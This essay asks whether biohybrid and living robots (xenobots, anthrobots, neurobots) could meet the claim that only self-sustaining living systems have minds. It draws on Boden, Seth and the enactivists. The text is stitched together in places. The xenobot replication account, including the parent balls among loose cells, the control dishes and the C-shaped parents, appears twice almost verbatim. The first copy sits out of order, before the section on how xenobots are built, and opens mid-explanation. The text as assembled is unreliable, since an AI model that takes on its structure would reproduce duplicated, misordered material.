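# Biohybrid and Living Robots as a Test of the Metabolism Requirement for Minds

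## What the metabolism requirement says

Some philosophers and scientists hold that only a living thing can have a mind. On their view, a computer program that writes essays or plans a journey has no mind and no experience because nothing it does keeps it in existence the way eating and breathing keep an animal alive. The metabolism requirement is their claim that a system must sustain itself through its own chemistry to have a mind or be conscious. Its main rival is computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of.

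Biologists and engineers now build machines out of living cells. They have assembled small moving bodies from frog cells, made robots that move when cultured muscle contracts, and wired neurons in a dish to computers. A machine that combines living cells or tissue with synthetic parts is called a biohybrid robot. Anyone who holds that an AI lacks a mind because it is not alive has to decide whether an AI built on living tissue would meet the metabolism requirement. Its cells burn sugar and repair themselves, but an incubator keeps them warm and a technician changes the liquid they sit in, so it is not obvious that the machine sustains itself. The answer depends on what counts as sustaining itself, which defenders of the requirement don't all define the same way.

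### Three senses of metabolism

The philosopher Margaret Boden's *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999) is about life rather than mind. It argues against "strong A-Life", the idea that a virtual creature inside a computer could be literally alive. Descriptions of life usually include self-organisation, growth, reproduction, adaptation, responsiveness and a few other properties. A programmer can restate nearly all of these in terms of information (reproduction becomes self-copying, for example), but metabolism is hard to restate this way. Whether a virtual creature could be alive therefore depends largely on how metabolism is defined, and Boden found three definitions in use.

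In the weakest sense of metabolism, a metabolising thing is a material system that needs energy to exist and persist. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, a longer version of the same paper, points out how little this rules out. The ecologist Tom Ray had filled a virtual world with strings of computer code that copied themselves and competed for memory. Those strings depend on energy as completely as a mouse does, and they disappear when the power is cut. Every chatbot also meets this condition, so anyone who denies minds to computers on the grounds that they lack metabolism must mean something stronger.

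In a second, stronger sense of metabolism, each creature has or collects its own finite packet of energy, spends it on what it does, and stops when it runs out. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots, the "tortoises" Elmer and Elsie, which wandered about the floor and periodically recharged their batteries. They metabolise in this sense, but simulated animals with a hunger score do not, because their packets of energy are only numbers. Boden found this definition inadequate because it takes the creature's body for granted. Biologists can't do that, since how a body comes to exist and how it lasts are much of what they are trying to explain.

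Her strongest sense therefore covers using and budgeting energy to build and maintain the body as well as to behave. An organism can't create matter from nothing, so it has to build its body from molecules it makes out of what it takes in. It constantly loses energy, so it has to keep exchanging energy with its surroundings. It also has to store some, because otherwise the first shortage would kill it. That requires a convertible energy currency inside the cell (adenosine triphosphate, or ATP, is the best known), reactions that build up and break down the stores, and a way to deal with waste, all kept roughly in balance.

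Metabolism in this sense excludes virtual creatures and robots made of metal and plastic. Boden even said that such robots don't have bodies, if a body is something that a living system makes and maintains. Her definition does not exclude all artificial life, because an artefact with a working biochemistry of its own, even an exotic one, might well deserve to count as alive. Defenders of the metabolism requirement use this strong sense and add a claim that is not part of Boden's definition, that only living things can have minds.

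### Biological naturalism, Searle's and Seth's

The philosopher John Searle coined the name *biological naturalism* for his proposed solution to the mind–body problem. In *Consciousness* (2000), he argues that brain processes cause conscious states, and that those states are higher-level features of the brain itself, as liquidity is a feature of water and not an extra substance. On this view, consciousness is a biological phenomenon in the same sense as digestion. This account does not require a conscious system to keep itself alive. It treats being alive as a background condition, since whatever neural activity turns out to be sufficient for consciousness would presumably be sufficient only in a subject who was alive and whose brain was active enough and at the right temperature. As EPFL's encyclopedia entry *Biological naturalism* points out, Searle also did not claim that only brains could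 produce consciousness. He thought a system needed the causal powers that brains have.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*), the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses the same name for a different claim: only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. From here on, "biological naturalism" means Seth's version. The difference matters for machines made of tissue. A follower of Searle has no particular reason to wonder whether a strip of cultured muscle without neurons is conscious, because it lacks the processes known to cause consciousness. A follower of Seth can't dismiss the possibility so quickly on those grounds, because the muscle is alive and Seth leaves open which living things are conscious.

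Seth's argument begins with a theory of perception called predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly predicts the signals reaching it and revises its predictions when the signals turn out differently. On this theory, a person consciously perceives the content of the brain's best current prediction. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, but for a different purpose. An animal needs to keep its blood pressure within bounds much more than it needs to estimate it accurately, so a prediction can serve as a target, which the body then acts to meet. Seth connects this difference in purpose with how experiences feel. Visual experience presents objects laid out in space, which suits a process for finding out what is there, while emotions and moods feel good or bad, which suits one for regulating the body and staying alive.

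From there the argument moves down in scale. Regulation doesn't stop at organs, since every neuron is also at work keeping itself intact, and this work can affect its signalling. The neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels proposed in 2023 that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging by-products of their own metabolism. A perfect silicon substitute for such a neuron would need a silicon metabolism as well, argues Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay for general readers. At the bottom of the scale is the cell's continual rebuilding of its own material and its own boundary. If the predictions behind experience grow out of bodily regulation, and bodily regulation grows out of this self-rebuilding, then there is no clean line at which one could cut the mind loose from the living matter. (Seth also makes the journey in reverse, from the cell up to perception,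 by way of the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how things that persist resist disorder.)

Seth separates two conclusions: a modest one, that we can only understand human consciousness in light of the fact that we are living, self-sustaining organisms, and a bold one, that consciousness depends on living material. He calls the modest one easier to defend, and that seems right. The neurons that fire to protect themselves are good evidence that a brain's signalling is hard to separate from its chemistry, but they are still some way short of evidence that experience is also hard to separate from it. Seth says his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether", and the objections to it are serious enough to need separate treatment.

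Seth also sets out five scenarios for conscious AI, which differ in how much the material matters. In the naïve scenario, consciousness is a kind of computation that emerges on its own as AI gets smarter. He attributes the appeal of this idea mostly to psychological bias. In the theory-based scenario, consciousness is still computation, but engineers would have to build it in by following a theory of consciousness, such as the theory that it consists in sharing information widely across the brain. If either scenario is correct, living tissue, such as neurons in a dish, contributes only the computation it performs.

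In the third scenario, consciousness is a kind of computation that only certain materials can carry out. Seth's example is "mortal" computation, which is inseparable from its particular hardware and ends when the hardware does. In the fourth, consciousness depends on properties other than computation, such as electromagnetic fields or the fine timing of signals, which another material might or might not be able to reproduce. Both scenarios have a version in which only living systems happen to meet the requirements. Seth leans toward the fifth, in which consciousness depends on the biological material itself, including its metabolism. A conscious AI would then have to be alive "in some relevant sense", though not necessarily carbon-based.

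A machine containing living cells seems the obvious first candidate for living AI, and Seth briefly considers something close to it. He notes that most things people design don't produce themselves. Synthetic biological systems come closest to being an exception, but arguably fall short because people have so far only modified cells, never made one from scratch. This objection is about how much of the system people designed. It gives no reason to doubt that the cells rebuild themselves, and if consciousness requires self-rebuilding, it's hard to see why the amount of human design should matter.

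### Enactivism, from Jonas to Di Paolo

Enactivism is the view that mind arises from the activity by which a living being keeps itself going and makes sense of its surroundings. Much of it goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote, in a line Seth also uses, "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence." Unlike a stone, which persists without doing anything, an organism soon stops being an organism if it stops exchanging matter with the world. Its continued existence is therefore never secure, and the things around it can help or harm it.

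The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela worked out what "keeping going" might consist of, and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. In their definition, which Boden quotes at length, an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. These components interact to keep regenerating the network, and they mark the system off as a distinct unit in space. The standard example is a living cell, which is usually contrasted with a car factory, since a factory produces cars and needs people to maintain it. Such systems are allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves or owe their organisation to something outside.

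Milan Zeleny published a computer model in 1977 that illustrates the idea. It contains units of raw material, a few catalysts, and links. When a catalyst meets two units of raw material, they turn into a link. Links bond into chains, and eventually a chain closes on itself and becomes a membrane with the catalyst inside. Raw material can pass through this membrane, but catalysts and loose links can't, so the reactions that produced the membrane continue inside it. When a piece of the membrane disintegrates, the broken ends can bond again. Neither Zeleny nor Maturana and Varela thought the model was alive, because self-production has to take place in physical space to count as life.

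Two of Maturana and Varela's stricter requirements apply to laboratory tissue. They would not call a set of chemical reactions that sustain one another in a test tube autopoietic, because the glass, rather than the reactions, sets the boundary. They also held that a living system that loses its autopoiesis, even temporarily, has died. Boden is less strict about metabolism, and would say that a frozen spore's life is suspended if the spore can still start up again. This dispute matters because laboratories routinely freeze and thaw cells, though it would be odd if whether something has a mind depended on the answer.

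Maturana and Varela gave no account of purpose. They denied that the processes in a living body have functions, and they refused to describe organisms as taking in information. Barrett, who has traced how enactivists came to speak of value and norms, credits a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Varela with applying Jonas's ideas to autopoiesis, and names Ezequiel Di Paolo as the leading figure in the later work.

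Autopoiesis is all or nothing, so a cell close to starving is exactly as autopoietic as one with plenty of food, and nothing in the definition makes starving worse for the cell as long as its network holds. But sugar can mean something to a bacterium only if the bacterium can be better or worse off while it is still alive. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added adaptivity, the ability of a system to register that it is nearing the limits within which it can survive and to act to move away from them. Suppose two cells are in water where the sugar is running out. One tolerates the decline until it dies or the sugar returns, while the other changes direction. Both produce themselves, but only the second is adaptive, so the falling sugar counts as bad only for the second. Barrett objects that when enactivists define their norms explicitly, the norms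 are purely negative (stay away from the limits of survival), yet the same writers use them to explain how a creature's life becomes richer, which avoiding death doesn't explain.

A system is precarious, in the sense Di Paolo developed in 2009, if its constituent processes would run down without support from the rest of the system. A wine glass is fragile but not precarious, because no part of it depends on what the other parts are doing. A candle flame comes much closer, because heat vaporises the wax, the burning vapour produces the heat, and each process stops if the other does. But the flame doesn't produce a membrane or adjust itself in response to a draught. A system can therefore be precarious without being autopoietic or adaptive, so it makes sense to consider each property separately.

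Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe the newer ideas as extensions of the original theory, "perhaps even departures" from it. Thompson had made the most thorough case for the whole programme in *Mind in Life* (2007), which argues that the organisation distinctive of mind is a richer version of the organisation already found in life. A favourite example in this literature is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which is food only because of what the bacterium's metabolism does with it. Enactivists call this activity sense-making and take it to be the simplest form of mind. A present-day enactivist would therefore need evidence that a machine has something at stake and acts accordingly, as well as evidence that its tissue is autopoietic.

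### Three claims that people run together

The claim that you need to be alive to have a mind can mean at least three things, each with different consequences for a robot that contains living cells.

One version of the requirement, Seth's biological naturalism, is that life is necessary for consciousness. If it is true, a computer made only of silicon chips is not conscious. Adding living tissue to a machine removes one reason to deny that it is conscious, but gives no reason to think that it is, because most living things might have no experience at all, and a muscle-driven robot could be among them.

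Biopsychism is the much stronger claim that life is sufficient for consciousness. Seth, who does not endorse it, traces it to the nineteenth-century biologist Ernst Haeckel and cites Thompson's recent work on it. If it is true, living neurons in a dish have some experience, but so does yeast, and the experience does not come from the wires or the robot.

The claim most central to enactivism is that life is necessary for agency or meaning. On this view, something can matter to a being, or count as its own goal, only if that being has to keep itself going. This claim does not directly concern experience, so one could hold that a bacterium has goals in this sense but feels nothing. To reach Seth's conclusion, one must add the premise that consciousness requires such meaning. Some enactivists accept that premise, but it needs its own argument.

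The label "enactivism" covers several claims that are easy to confuse. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) classify objections to the idea of conscious computers, including several enactivist ones. Some concern the coupling between a system and its environment, some concern analogue processing or sheer biological complexity, and one is that consciousness requires being part of a living system, however that system is organised. Biohybrids might meet this last requirement, since a chip wired into living tissue could loosely count as part of a living system. Boden would disagree. She concluded that pacemakers and artificial limbs are not strictly alive, however well they work with the body, because metabolism neither builds nor maintains them.

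### Five questions for every case

The views above give five questions to ask about any machine with living parts. The questions about energy and self-production come from the strong sense of metabolism and from autopoiesis, and those about precariousness and adaptivity come from Di Paolo. The question about behaviour is a practical version of Jonas's point. The table applies the questions to a swimming bacterium and a battery-powered robot vacuum cleaner.

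| Question | Bacterium | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Energy: does it turn food into work by its own chemistry? | Yes. It breaks down sugar and uses the energy to swim and grow. | No. Its battery stores electricity from a power station. |
| Self-production: does it rebuild its parts and its boundary? | Yes. It makes its own proteins and membrane. | No. A factory made its parts, and the owner replaces them. |
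| Precariousness: would its processes stop without one another? | Yes. Without the membrane the chemistry disperses, and without the chemistry the membrane decays. | Only while it is running. Switched off, the parts keep for years on a shelf. |
| Adaptivity: does it register and counter threats to its survival? | Yes. It changes course as conditions get worse. | In a thin sense. When the charge is low it returns to its dock. |
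| Behaviour: does what it does affect whether it survives? | Yes. If it swims the wrong way it may starve. | Hardly. If it misses the dock it stops, and works again once somebody charges it. |

The vacuum cleaner gets a partial score on adaptivity. Much like Grey Walter's tortoises, it monitors a quantity and acts when that quantity gets too low. Seth allows that a robot with real needs for energy and repair could have genuine, non-biological self-regulation while still lacking autopoiesis. But the vacuum cleaner protects its ability to go on cleaning, and a charger can undo any damage from a flat battery, whereas when a bacterium runs out of energy, the system that does the regulating falls apart.

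Each question can have different answers for a biohybrid machine's single cells, its tissue, and the whole device, so one has to ask it at all three levels. A heart muscle cell in a dish turns sugar into work and maintains its own membrane, so it does well on energy and self-production. The sheet of tissue it belongs to may hold together only because somebody supplied a scaffold. The device around it may include a plastic body and a battery that nothing in the system could repair. Someone who calls the robot alive and someone who calls it a machine with live cells in it may agree on all the facts but have different levels in mind.

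Depending on outside help does not by itself make a tissue fail the metabolism requirement. Tissue in a laboratory depends on life support, the external equipment and handling that supply it with nutrients, gas and warmth and remove its waste. A muscle cell in a human leg can't feed itself either, and relies on the lungs for oxygen and the gut for sugar. But the leg belongs to an animal that gets its food partly by walking. When a cultured muscle pulls a robot across a dish, a technician usually supplies its nutrients regardless of where the robot goes.

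## Xenobots and anthrobots: bodies assembled from frog and human cells

A xenobot is a moving clump of cells, about a millimetre long or less, that biologists build from embryos of the African clawed frog (*Xenopus laevis*). It lives on yolk from the frog's eggs, so nobody needs to feed it. It contains no plastic, battery or wiring, so every part of it is living tissue. It is harder to say whether the clump sustains itself as a whole or is just a lot of living cells stuck together.

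"Kinematic" here means copying by moving parts together rather than by growth. The mathematician John von Neumann had imagined a machine that copied itself this way, and some molecules do it, but nobody had seen it in an animal or plant.

The researchers placed 12 ciliated balls in a dish 60 millimetres across, among roughly 60,000 loose cells of the same kind the balls were made from. They turned off the imaging lights, because their heat stirs the water, and left the dish alone for 20 hours. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles, and the cells stuck together. Piles of at least 50 cells could tighten into new balls, grow cilia over about five days and start swimming. The researchers then moved these offspring to a clean dish to mature, chose the 12 largest and put them among fresh loose cells to start the next round.

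As a control, the team also watched dishes of loose cells without swimmers. No offspring formed at any cell density they tried, so currents and the cells' natural stickiness are not enough, and the parents' movement contributes.

In four of five trials with ball-shaped parents, the process stopped after one generation of offspring, and in the fifth it stopped after two. Each generation was smaller and less numerous than the last, until the offspring were too small to develop into swimmers. Tripling the density of loose cells barely increased the offspring's size.

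The team therefore used the evolutionary algorithm to look for a better parent shape. It often produced a C, whose narrow mouth traps loose cells and carries them along. Blackiston carved 12 parents in this shape, and their offspring were larger. Three trials with C-shaped parents reached two, three and four generations, and the shortest ended early because of a fungal infection. They averaged 3 generations, compared with 1.2 for ball-shaped parents. Eight trials are not many, but the result makes sense because, across all eight, larger first offspring went with more generations.

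The C-shaped parents produce spherical offspring. In Dezeen's *Living robots evolve to procreate in “astounding” scientific breakthrough*, Sam Kriegman, the computer scientist who led the study, explained that these cells naturally form spheres when they touch. Getting parents to produce offspring of a chosen shape was left for future work. The computer's design thus makes the first offspring larger, but every generation after the parents consists of ordinary spheres.

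The paper describes this form of replication as arising "spontaneously", which is true in that no one altered the cells' genes or bred them for it. But Blackiston later called the process fragile and said the investigator must carefully balance several inputs. He also told EMBS, a biomedical engineering society, that the offspring shrank only because of the conditions the team had set. Better conditions, which someone would still have to provide, might allow more generations.

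### How to build a xenobot

The first xenobots began as computer designs. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) used an evolutionary algorithm. They gave it a goal, such as travelling as far as possible in ten seconds, and two kinds of building block, a passive one representing skin and a contracting one representing heart muscle. The algorithm generated random arrangements, simulated how each would move, deleted the worse ones and replaced them with slightly altered copies of the better ones. The team ran it 100 times from different starting points.

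The first designs didn't work outside the computer. They bounded over simulated dry land, spending an average of 47% of each stride off the ground, while the real tissue always kept part of its underside on the dish. So the team added water to the simulation and randomised when each muscle block contracted, which favoured shapes that would move forward whatever the timing of their muscles. They also rejected designs that were more than half muscle, partly because muscle burns energy quickly and shortens the body's life, and designs with very narrow gaps, because healing tissue closes them. The narrowest gap that lasted was 100 micrometres, or 12% of the body's length, so a whole xenobot was a little over 0.8 millimetres long.

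Douglas Blackiston, a biologist at Tufts University, built the bodies by hand. He put a piece of tissue that would have become heart between two pieces that would have become skin, let them heal together for an hour, and later carved the result with forceps and a hot wire. Frog skin normally grows cilia, tiny beating hairs that can propel the body through water. The team suppressed the cilia, so any movement had to come from the heart muscle.

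The six bodies that Blackiston built to one design moved in the direction the simulation had predicted. When the researchers turned them upside down, they travelled a much shorter distance, as did the simulated version. This is good evidence that the shape and the placement of the muscle produced the movement. The heart cells also began beating in sync, which nobody had designed them to do, and the bodies closed cuts in their tissue. They could move for days or weeks without added nutrients.

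Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues (2021) introduced a later kind of xenobot in *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*. It keeps its cilia and needs neither muscle nor carving. A piece of skin-forming tissue from a day-old embryo closes into a ball within about an hour, and after roughly four days it can swim, usually along a corkscrew path. The ball has about 3,000 cells and lives for 10 to 14 days, then sheds cells and falls apart as its yolk runs out.

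Xenobots get a little life support. The laboratory keeps them at 14 °C in a mild salt solution, changes the solution three times a week and adds an antibiotic.

### Replication from loose cells

Swimming xenobots push small objects into piles as they move. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) replaced the objects with loose frog cells, and the piles turned into new xenobots. "Kinematic" means copying by moving parts together rather than by growth. Some molecules copy themselves this way, and the mathematician John von Neumann had imagined a machine that would, but nobody had seen an animal or plant do it.

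The researchers placed 12 ciliated balls in a dish 60 millimetres across, among roughly 60,000 loose cells of the same kind that the balls came from. They turned off the imaging lights, whose heat stirs the water, and left the dish alone for 20 hours. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells together, and the cells stuck. Piles of at least 50 cells could tighten into new balls, grow cilia over about five days and start swimming. The researchers moved these offspring to a clean dish to mature, then put the 12 largest among fresh loose cells to start the next round.

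As a control, the team also watched dishes of loose cells without swimmers. No offspring formed at any cell density they tried, so currents and the cells' natural stickiness are not enough, and the parents' movement contributes.

The process soon stops. In four of five trials with ball-shaped parents, the balls produced one generation of offspring, and in the fifth they produced two. Each generation had fewer and smaller offspring than the last, until they were too small to develop into swimmers. Tripling the density of loose cells barely increased the offspring's size.

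The team therefore used the evolutionary algorithm to search for a better parent shape. It often produced a C, whose narrow mouth traps loose cells and carries them along. The team carved 12 parents in this shape, and their offspring were larger. Three trials with C-shaped parents lasted two, three and four generations, though a fungal infection ended the shortest one early. The average was 3 generations, compared with 1.2 for the ball-shaped parents. Eight trials in total are not many, but the result makes sense because larger first offspring went with more generations across all of them.

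The C-shaped parents have spherical offspring. In Dezeen's *Living robots evolve to procreate in “astounding” scientific breakthrough*, Sam Kriegman, the study's lead author, explained that these cells naturally form spheres when they touch. Getting parents to produce offspring of a chosen shape was left for future work. The computer's design thus lets the first offspring start out larger, but they and all later generations are ordinary spheres.

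Kriegman and colleagues say this form of replication arises "spontaneously", which is true in that no one altered the cells' genes or bred them for it. But Blackiston later called the process fragile and said the investigator has to balance several inputs carefully. He also told EMBS, a biomedical engineering society, that the offspring shrank only because of the conditions the team had set. More generations might be possible if someone provided better conditions.

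### Anthrobots: the same idea with adult human cells

Frog embryo cells are unusually convenient to build with because they carry their own food and can still become many kinds of tissue. In *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) showed that neither property is essential. They grew swimming bodies, which they named anthrobots, from adult human airway cells.

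The researchers embedded single cells in a gel for two weeks, and the cells multiplied into hollow balls with cilia on the inside, where they couldn't propel the balls. The team then dissolved the gel and moved the balls to liquid in non-stick dishes. Within about a week, the balls had reorganised so that the cilia faced outwards, and many began to swim. A drug that blocks cilia sharply reduced the movement.

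Anthrobots are between 30 and 500 micrometres across and swim at 5 to 50 micrometres per second. Some swim in tight circles and others fairly straight, depending largely on their shape and where their cilia are. About half of the 2,281 balls the team examined never moved during three weeks of observation, although most of those had cilia. Anthrobots live for 45 to 60 days, much longer than xenobots, but they depend on a nutrient liquid that the laboratory replaces every three days.

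The researchers also scratched sheets of human neurons growing in a dish. Anthrobots travelled across the scratches and induced the gaps to close. This is surprising for airway cells, and it might have medical uses, especially if doctors could make anthrobots from a patient's own cells. But the nutrient liquid keeps an anthrobot alive whether or not the neurons grow back, so the repair is not evidence that the anthrobot has anything at stake.

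In *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025) followed anthrobots from formation to death and found that they could heal after damage. The original paper had described each anthrobot as starting from one cell, but when the team tracked 28 of them in the gel, 16 never grew, nine formed when growing balls merged, and only three grew from a single cell without merging.

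Gene activity also changed as the single cells turned into balls, with 8,992 of 22,518 gene transcripts (the working copies cells make of their genes) becoming significantly more or less common. The genes that became more active included some that normally help lay out an embryo. The anthrobots also appeared younger than the cells they came from, based on chemical marks on the DNA that track ageing.

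The striking number of changed transcripts comes from comparing the original cells with balls that had just left the gel, when their cilia still faced inwards and they couldn't swim. Other laboratories grow balls like these as ordinary models of the airway. Much of the change may therefore come from forming a ball of tissue in a gel, and it is weak evidence about what is special about a body that moves.

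### Neurobots: a xenobot with neurons inside

Neither xenobots nor anthrobots have neurons. In *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) put neurons into swimming xenobots and called the results neurobots. They could do this because a freshly cut piece of frog embryo tissue stays open like a bowl for about half an hour, which leaves time to put something inside. Also, cells from the same part of the embryo turn into neurons if they are kept apart for at least three hours.

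The team separated cells from about 50 embryos, waited three hours, let the cells clump together again and placed the clumps in the bowls. They compared the neurobots with swimmers without implants and with "sham" neurobots, whose implanted cells had spent no more than 30 minutes apart and so didn't become neurons. The shams were included because extra tissue alone could change how a swimmer moves.

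The cells implanted in the neurobots became neurons. They grew fibres towards one another and towards the surface, and showed signs of synapses, the junctions where neurons communicate. The team also recorded the changes in calcium that accompany neural activity. No two neurobots had the same wiring. Like plain swimmers, they lived on their yolk for 9 or 10 days.

In half-hour recordings, neurobots travelled about as far as plain swimmers, at about the same average speed, but they spent less time idle and their paths were more complex. Fotowat and colleagues measured complexity by counting the separate rhythms in a path, so a steady circle scores one and a path with loops inside loops scores higher.

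The shams give some reason to doubt that the neurons were steering. Their paths were also more complex than those of plain swimmers, though the difference was not statistically significant, and Fotowat and colleagues concluded that something other than neural signalling explains at least part of the effect. Neurobots with more nerve fibres did not have more complex paths, but they did tend to have fewer ciliated cells for their size, so the neurons might change how a neurobot swims just by changing its surface.

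A drug experiment gives somewhat better evidence that the neurons do something. The drug causes seizures in animals by blocking receptors for GABA, a chemical that many neurons use to quiet one another. Under the drug, 14 of 16 plain swimmers moved in simpler paths. Some neurobots' paths became simpler and others more complex, with no significant change on average, and the difference between the two groups was significant. The neurons may have counteracted the drug's effect on the skin. But the researchers note that the neurons could also have produced this difference indirectly, through their effect on the surface cells. The experiment had no sham group, which might have helped to distinguish these explanations.

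Gene activity was similar in the shams and the plain swimmers. The neurobots had higher activity than either in genes involved in building a nervous system and, more surprisingly, in genes linked to vision. It would be worth testing whether neurobots respond to light, because the active genes alone are weak evidence that they can sense it.

### Robot, organism or frog skin?

Some developmental biologists object that xenobots are nothing new, just ordinary explants with an exciting name. Most xenobots come from the *animal cap*, a piece of the embryo that biologists have long cut out and grown in dishes. Left alone, it becomes a ball of skin with beating cilia, and biologists have known for decades that such tissue can move itself.

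In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues (2023) each responded with a separate commentary. Blackiston conceded that the simplest xenobots are animal caps, and wrote that scientists should call them that unless somebody has designed their movement or uses it for a task. (Kriegman added that early tadpoles glide in the same way and at the same speed.) Blackiston avoids the word "xenobot" and prefers "biomachine". But he thought the objection ignored the bodies with heart muscle and those he had carved into shapes.

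Blackiston defends the word "robot". He thinks something is a robot if people designed it and it autonomously does a job they specified, whatever it is made of. Engineers already accept robots in which heart muscle moves a synthetic frame, so he sees no reason to refuse the name when the frame is living skin. He would not call his constructs organisms, though, under any definition of the word.

Anthrobots face the same objection. At least three other groups have grown balls of human airway tissue with cilia on the outside and treat them as organoids, small tissue models for studying the lung. Gumuskaya and colleagues acknowledge this work and present their own contribution as studying how such balls behave and what people could use them for. That seems fair, but it means the difference between an organoid and an anthrobot depends partly on the interests of the people growing it.

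The name makes no difference to the metabolism requirement, because the tissue has the same chemistry either way. But the objection matters for the stronger claim that these cells show some kind of intelligence by inventing a new body. If frog skin cells form a swimming ball whenever somebody cuts them out of the embryo, the ball is much weaker evidence of inventiveness.

The biologist Michael Levin, a co-author of all the xenobot, anthrobot and neurobot experiments above, makes a claim of this kind. In a 2021 University of Vermont press release, he credited the frog cells' replication to their "collective intelligence". He also calls living tissue an *agential material*, meaning that its parts have some behaviour of their own, preferred states and some ability to make decisions, so an engineer does better to influence what they do than to control every detail. Levin considers a xenobot a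 "proto-organism" that frog skin cells form by default once signals from the rest of the embryo no longer direct them.

The best argument for Levin's view is that one genome can produce very different bodies. *There’s Plenty of Room Right Here* illustrates this with a diagram in which the same frog genome leads to either a tadpole or a xenobot, depending on the cells' surroundings. The genome clearly doesn't contain a fixed plan for one body. But cells could also build both bodies by following simple local rules, such as sticking to their neighbours and growing cilia on whichever surface faces the water. To show that cells have goals, we would need evidence that they can reach the same result by a different route when something blocks the usual one.

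*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Levin co-wrote, classifies xenobots, anthrobots and neurobots under "basal cognition", meaning minimal cognitive abilities that don't rely on a nervous system. It describes their collective behaviour as goal-directed. The paper defines cognition broadly, as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information. This definition allows for cognition in artificial systems, so it isn't a version of the metabolism requirement. Someone could accept all the paper's claims about xenobots and still think that a mind doesn't need living material.

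Some of Levin's collaborators are more cautious about what xenobots can do. Kriegman writes that individual cells can sense and signal to their neighbours, but that the xenobot as a whole has no known way to use what it senses to guide its movement. A xenobot may look interested when it suddenly turns around or keeps returning to an object, but Kriegman points out that a bundle of blind motors does the same when something tips it into a new position. Blackiston compares the cilia and muscle to "windup toys" and says the data don't support the claims of cognition that some journalists have made for the constructs.

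Other writers claim more for xenobots than the people who built them do. *Wetware network-based AI* lists "environmental memory" among their abilities. The molecular memory that Blackiston and colleagues reported in 2021 was a protein that changes when light of a particular wavelength hits it, which lets a researcher check afterwards whether the light reached the xenobot. For this to be memory in the psychological sense, the xenobot would have to behave differently because of that change. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* more cautiously describes xenobots as having an "unknown learning capacity".

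A xenobot is hard to classify under Seth's biological naturalism. Its cells are alive, so the grounds on which the theory rules out conscious computers don't apply to it. But Seth's argument starts from a brain that predicts and regulates the state of a body, and a xenobot has no brain. A neurobot has neurons, but there is no evidence yet that they regulate anything it needs to survive. If living material is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, these experiments give no positive reason to think that a xenobot or a neurobot feels anything.

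### The five questions

The answers depend on whether one looks at the cells or at the whole body.

| Question | Xenobot | Anthrobot |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Yes. Its cells use up their yolk. | Yes. Its cells use nutrients from the liquid around them. |
| Self-production | Its cells make new parts, and its body closes wounds. It can't feed itself to replace what it uses. | More fully. It grows from one or a few cells and builds its body out of what it absorbs. |
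| Precariousness | Yes for each cell, but the cells depend on one another only loosely. | Probably much the same. |
| Adaptivity | It repairs damage, but there is no evidence that it steers away from danger. | Much the same. |
| Behaviour | Swimming does not bring it food. | Swimming does not bring it food. |

Both bodies largely meet the energy part of the metabolism requirement. As a whole, a xenobot fits the second of Boden's three senses of metabolism, in which a creature runs on its own packet of energy and stops when that is used up. Its cells come close to her strongest sense while the yolk lasts, because they also use the energy to build new structures, such as the cilia that a new ball of frog skin lacks but grows within a few days.

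A xenobot can live on yolk and still produce itself, just as a chick in an egg builds its own body from food the hen supplied. But the chick is also building a gut and a beak, which will let it feed itself later. A xenobot has no organs for feeding, so its self-production ends when the yolk runs out.

Replication doesn't make up for this, because copying oneself is different from producing oneself. A mule is sterile, yet it constantly rebuilds its own body. A xenobot that sweeps loose cells together may create a copy of itself, but this doesn't help maintain its own body.

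The parent also contributes very little to the copy. According to Science News' *Tiny living machines called xenobots can create copies of themselves* (2021), reproducing organisms usually pass some of their own material to their offspring. A xenobot's offspring consist entirely of cells that were already complete, with their own membranes, genes and yolk. To make each pool of loose cells, the researchers combined tissue from 30 embryos. Because frogs produce the cells and the xenobot pushes them together, the xenobot is more like Maturana and Varela's car factory than like a living cell, although, unlike a car factory, it makes something that resembles itself.

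Drawing the boundary of the system more widely does not avoid this conclusion. Solé and colleagues suggest that a xenobot belongs to an extended network that includes the experimenters and their design tools, so it is unclear where the organism ends. If the frogs and the technicians are part of the system, the system supplies its own cells. But that system includes people, who already have minds, so its self-production is not evidence either way about whether the xenobot itself has one.

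The single cells are clearly precarious, because they die when their chemistry stops, but it is less clear that the body is. In the replication experiment, loose cells survived for hours on their own before becoming part of a new body, so a frog cell at this stage doesn't urgently need the others. The finished ball does have some division of labour. Fotowat and colleagues describe cells that regulate salt, cells that secrete mucus and cells whose serotonin is thought to make the cilia beat faster. The cells therefore support one another to some extent, but each lives mainly on its own yolk.

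An organism can be adaptive without looking for food. An adult mayfly doesn't eat, but it can still avoid danger. So a xenobot, which lives on stored yolk, may still be adaptive, depending on whether it registers threats and counters them. Its salt-regulating cells may do this chemically, if they work as they do in a tadpole. Wound closure may be another example, although Kriegman thinks that particles that stick together blindly would heal in much the same way.

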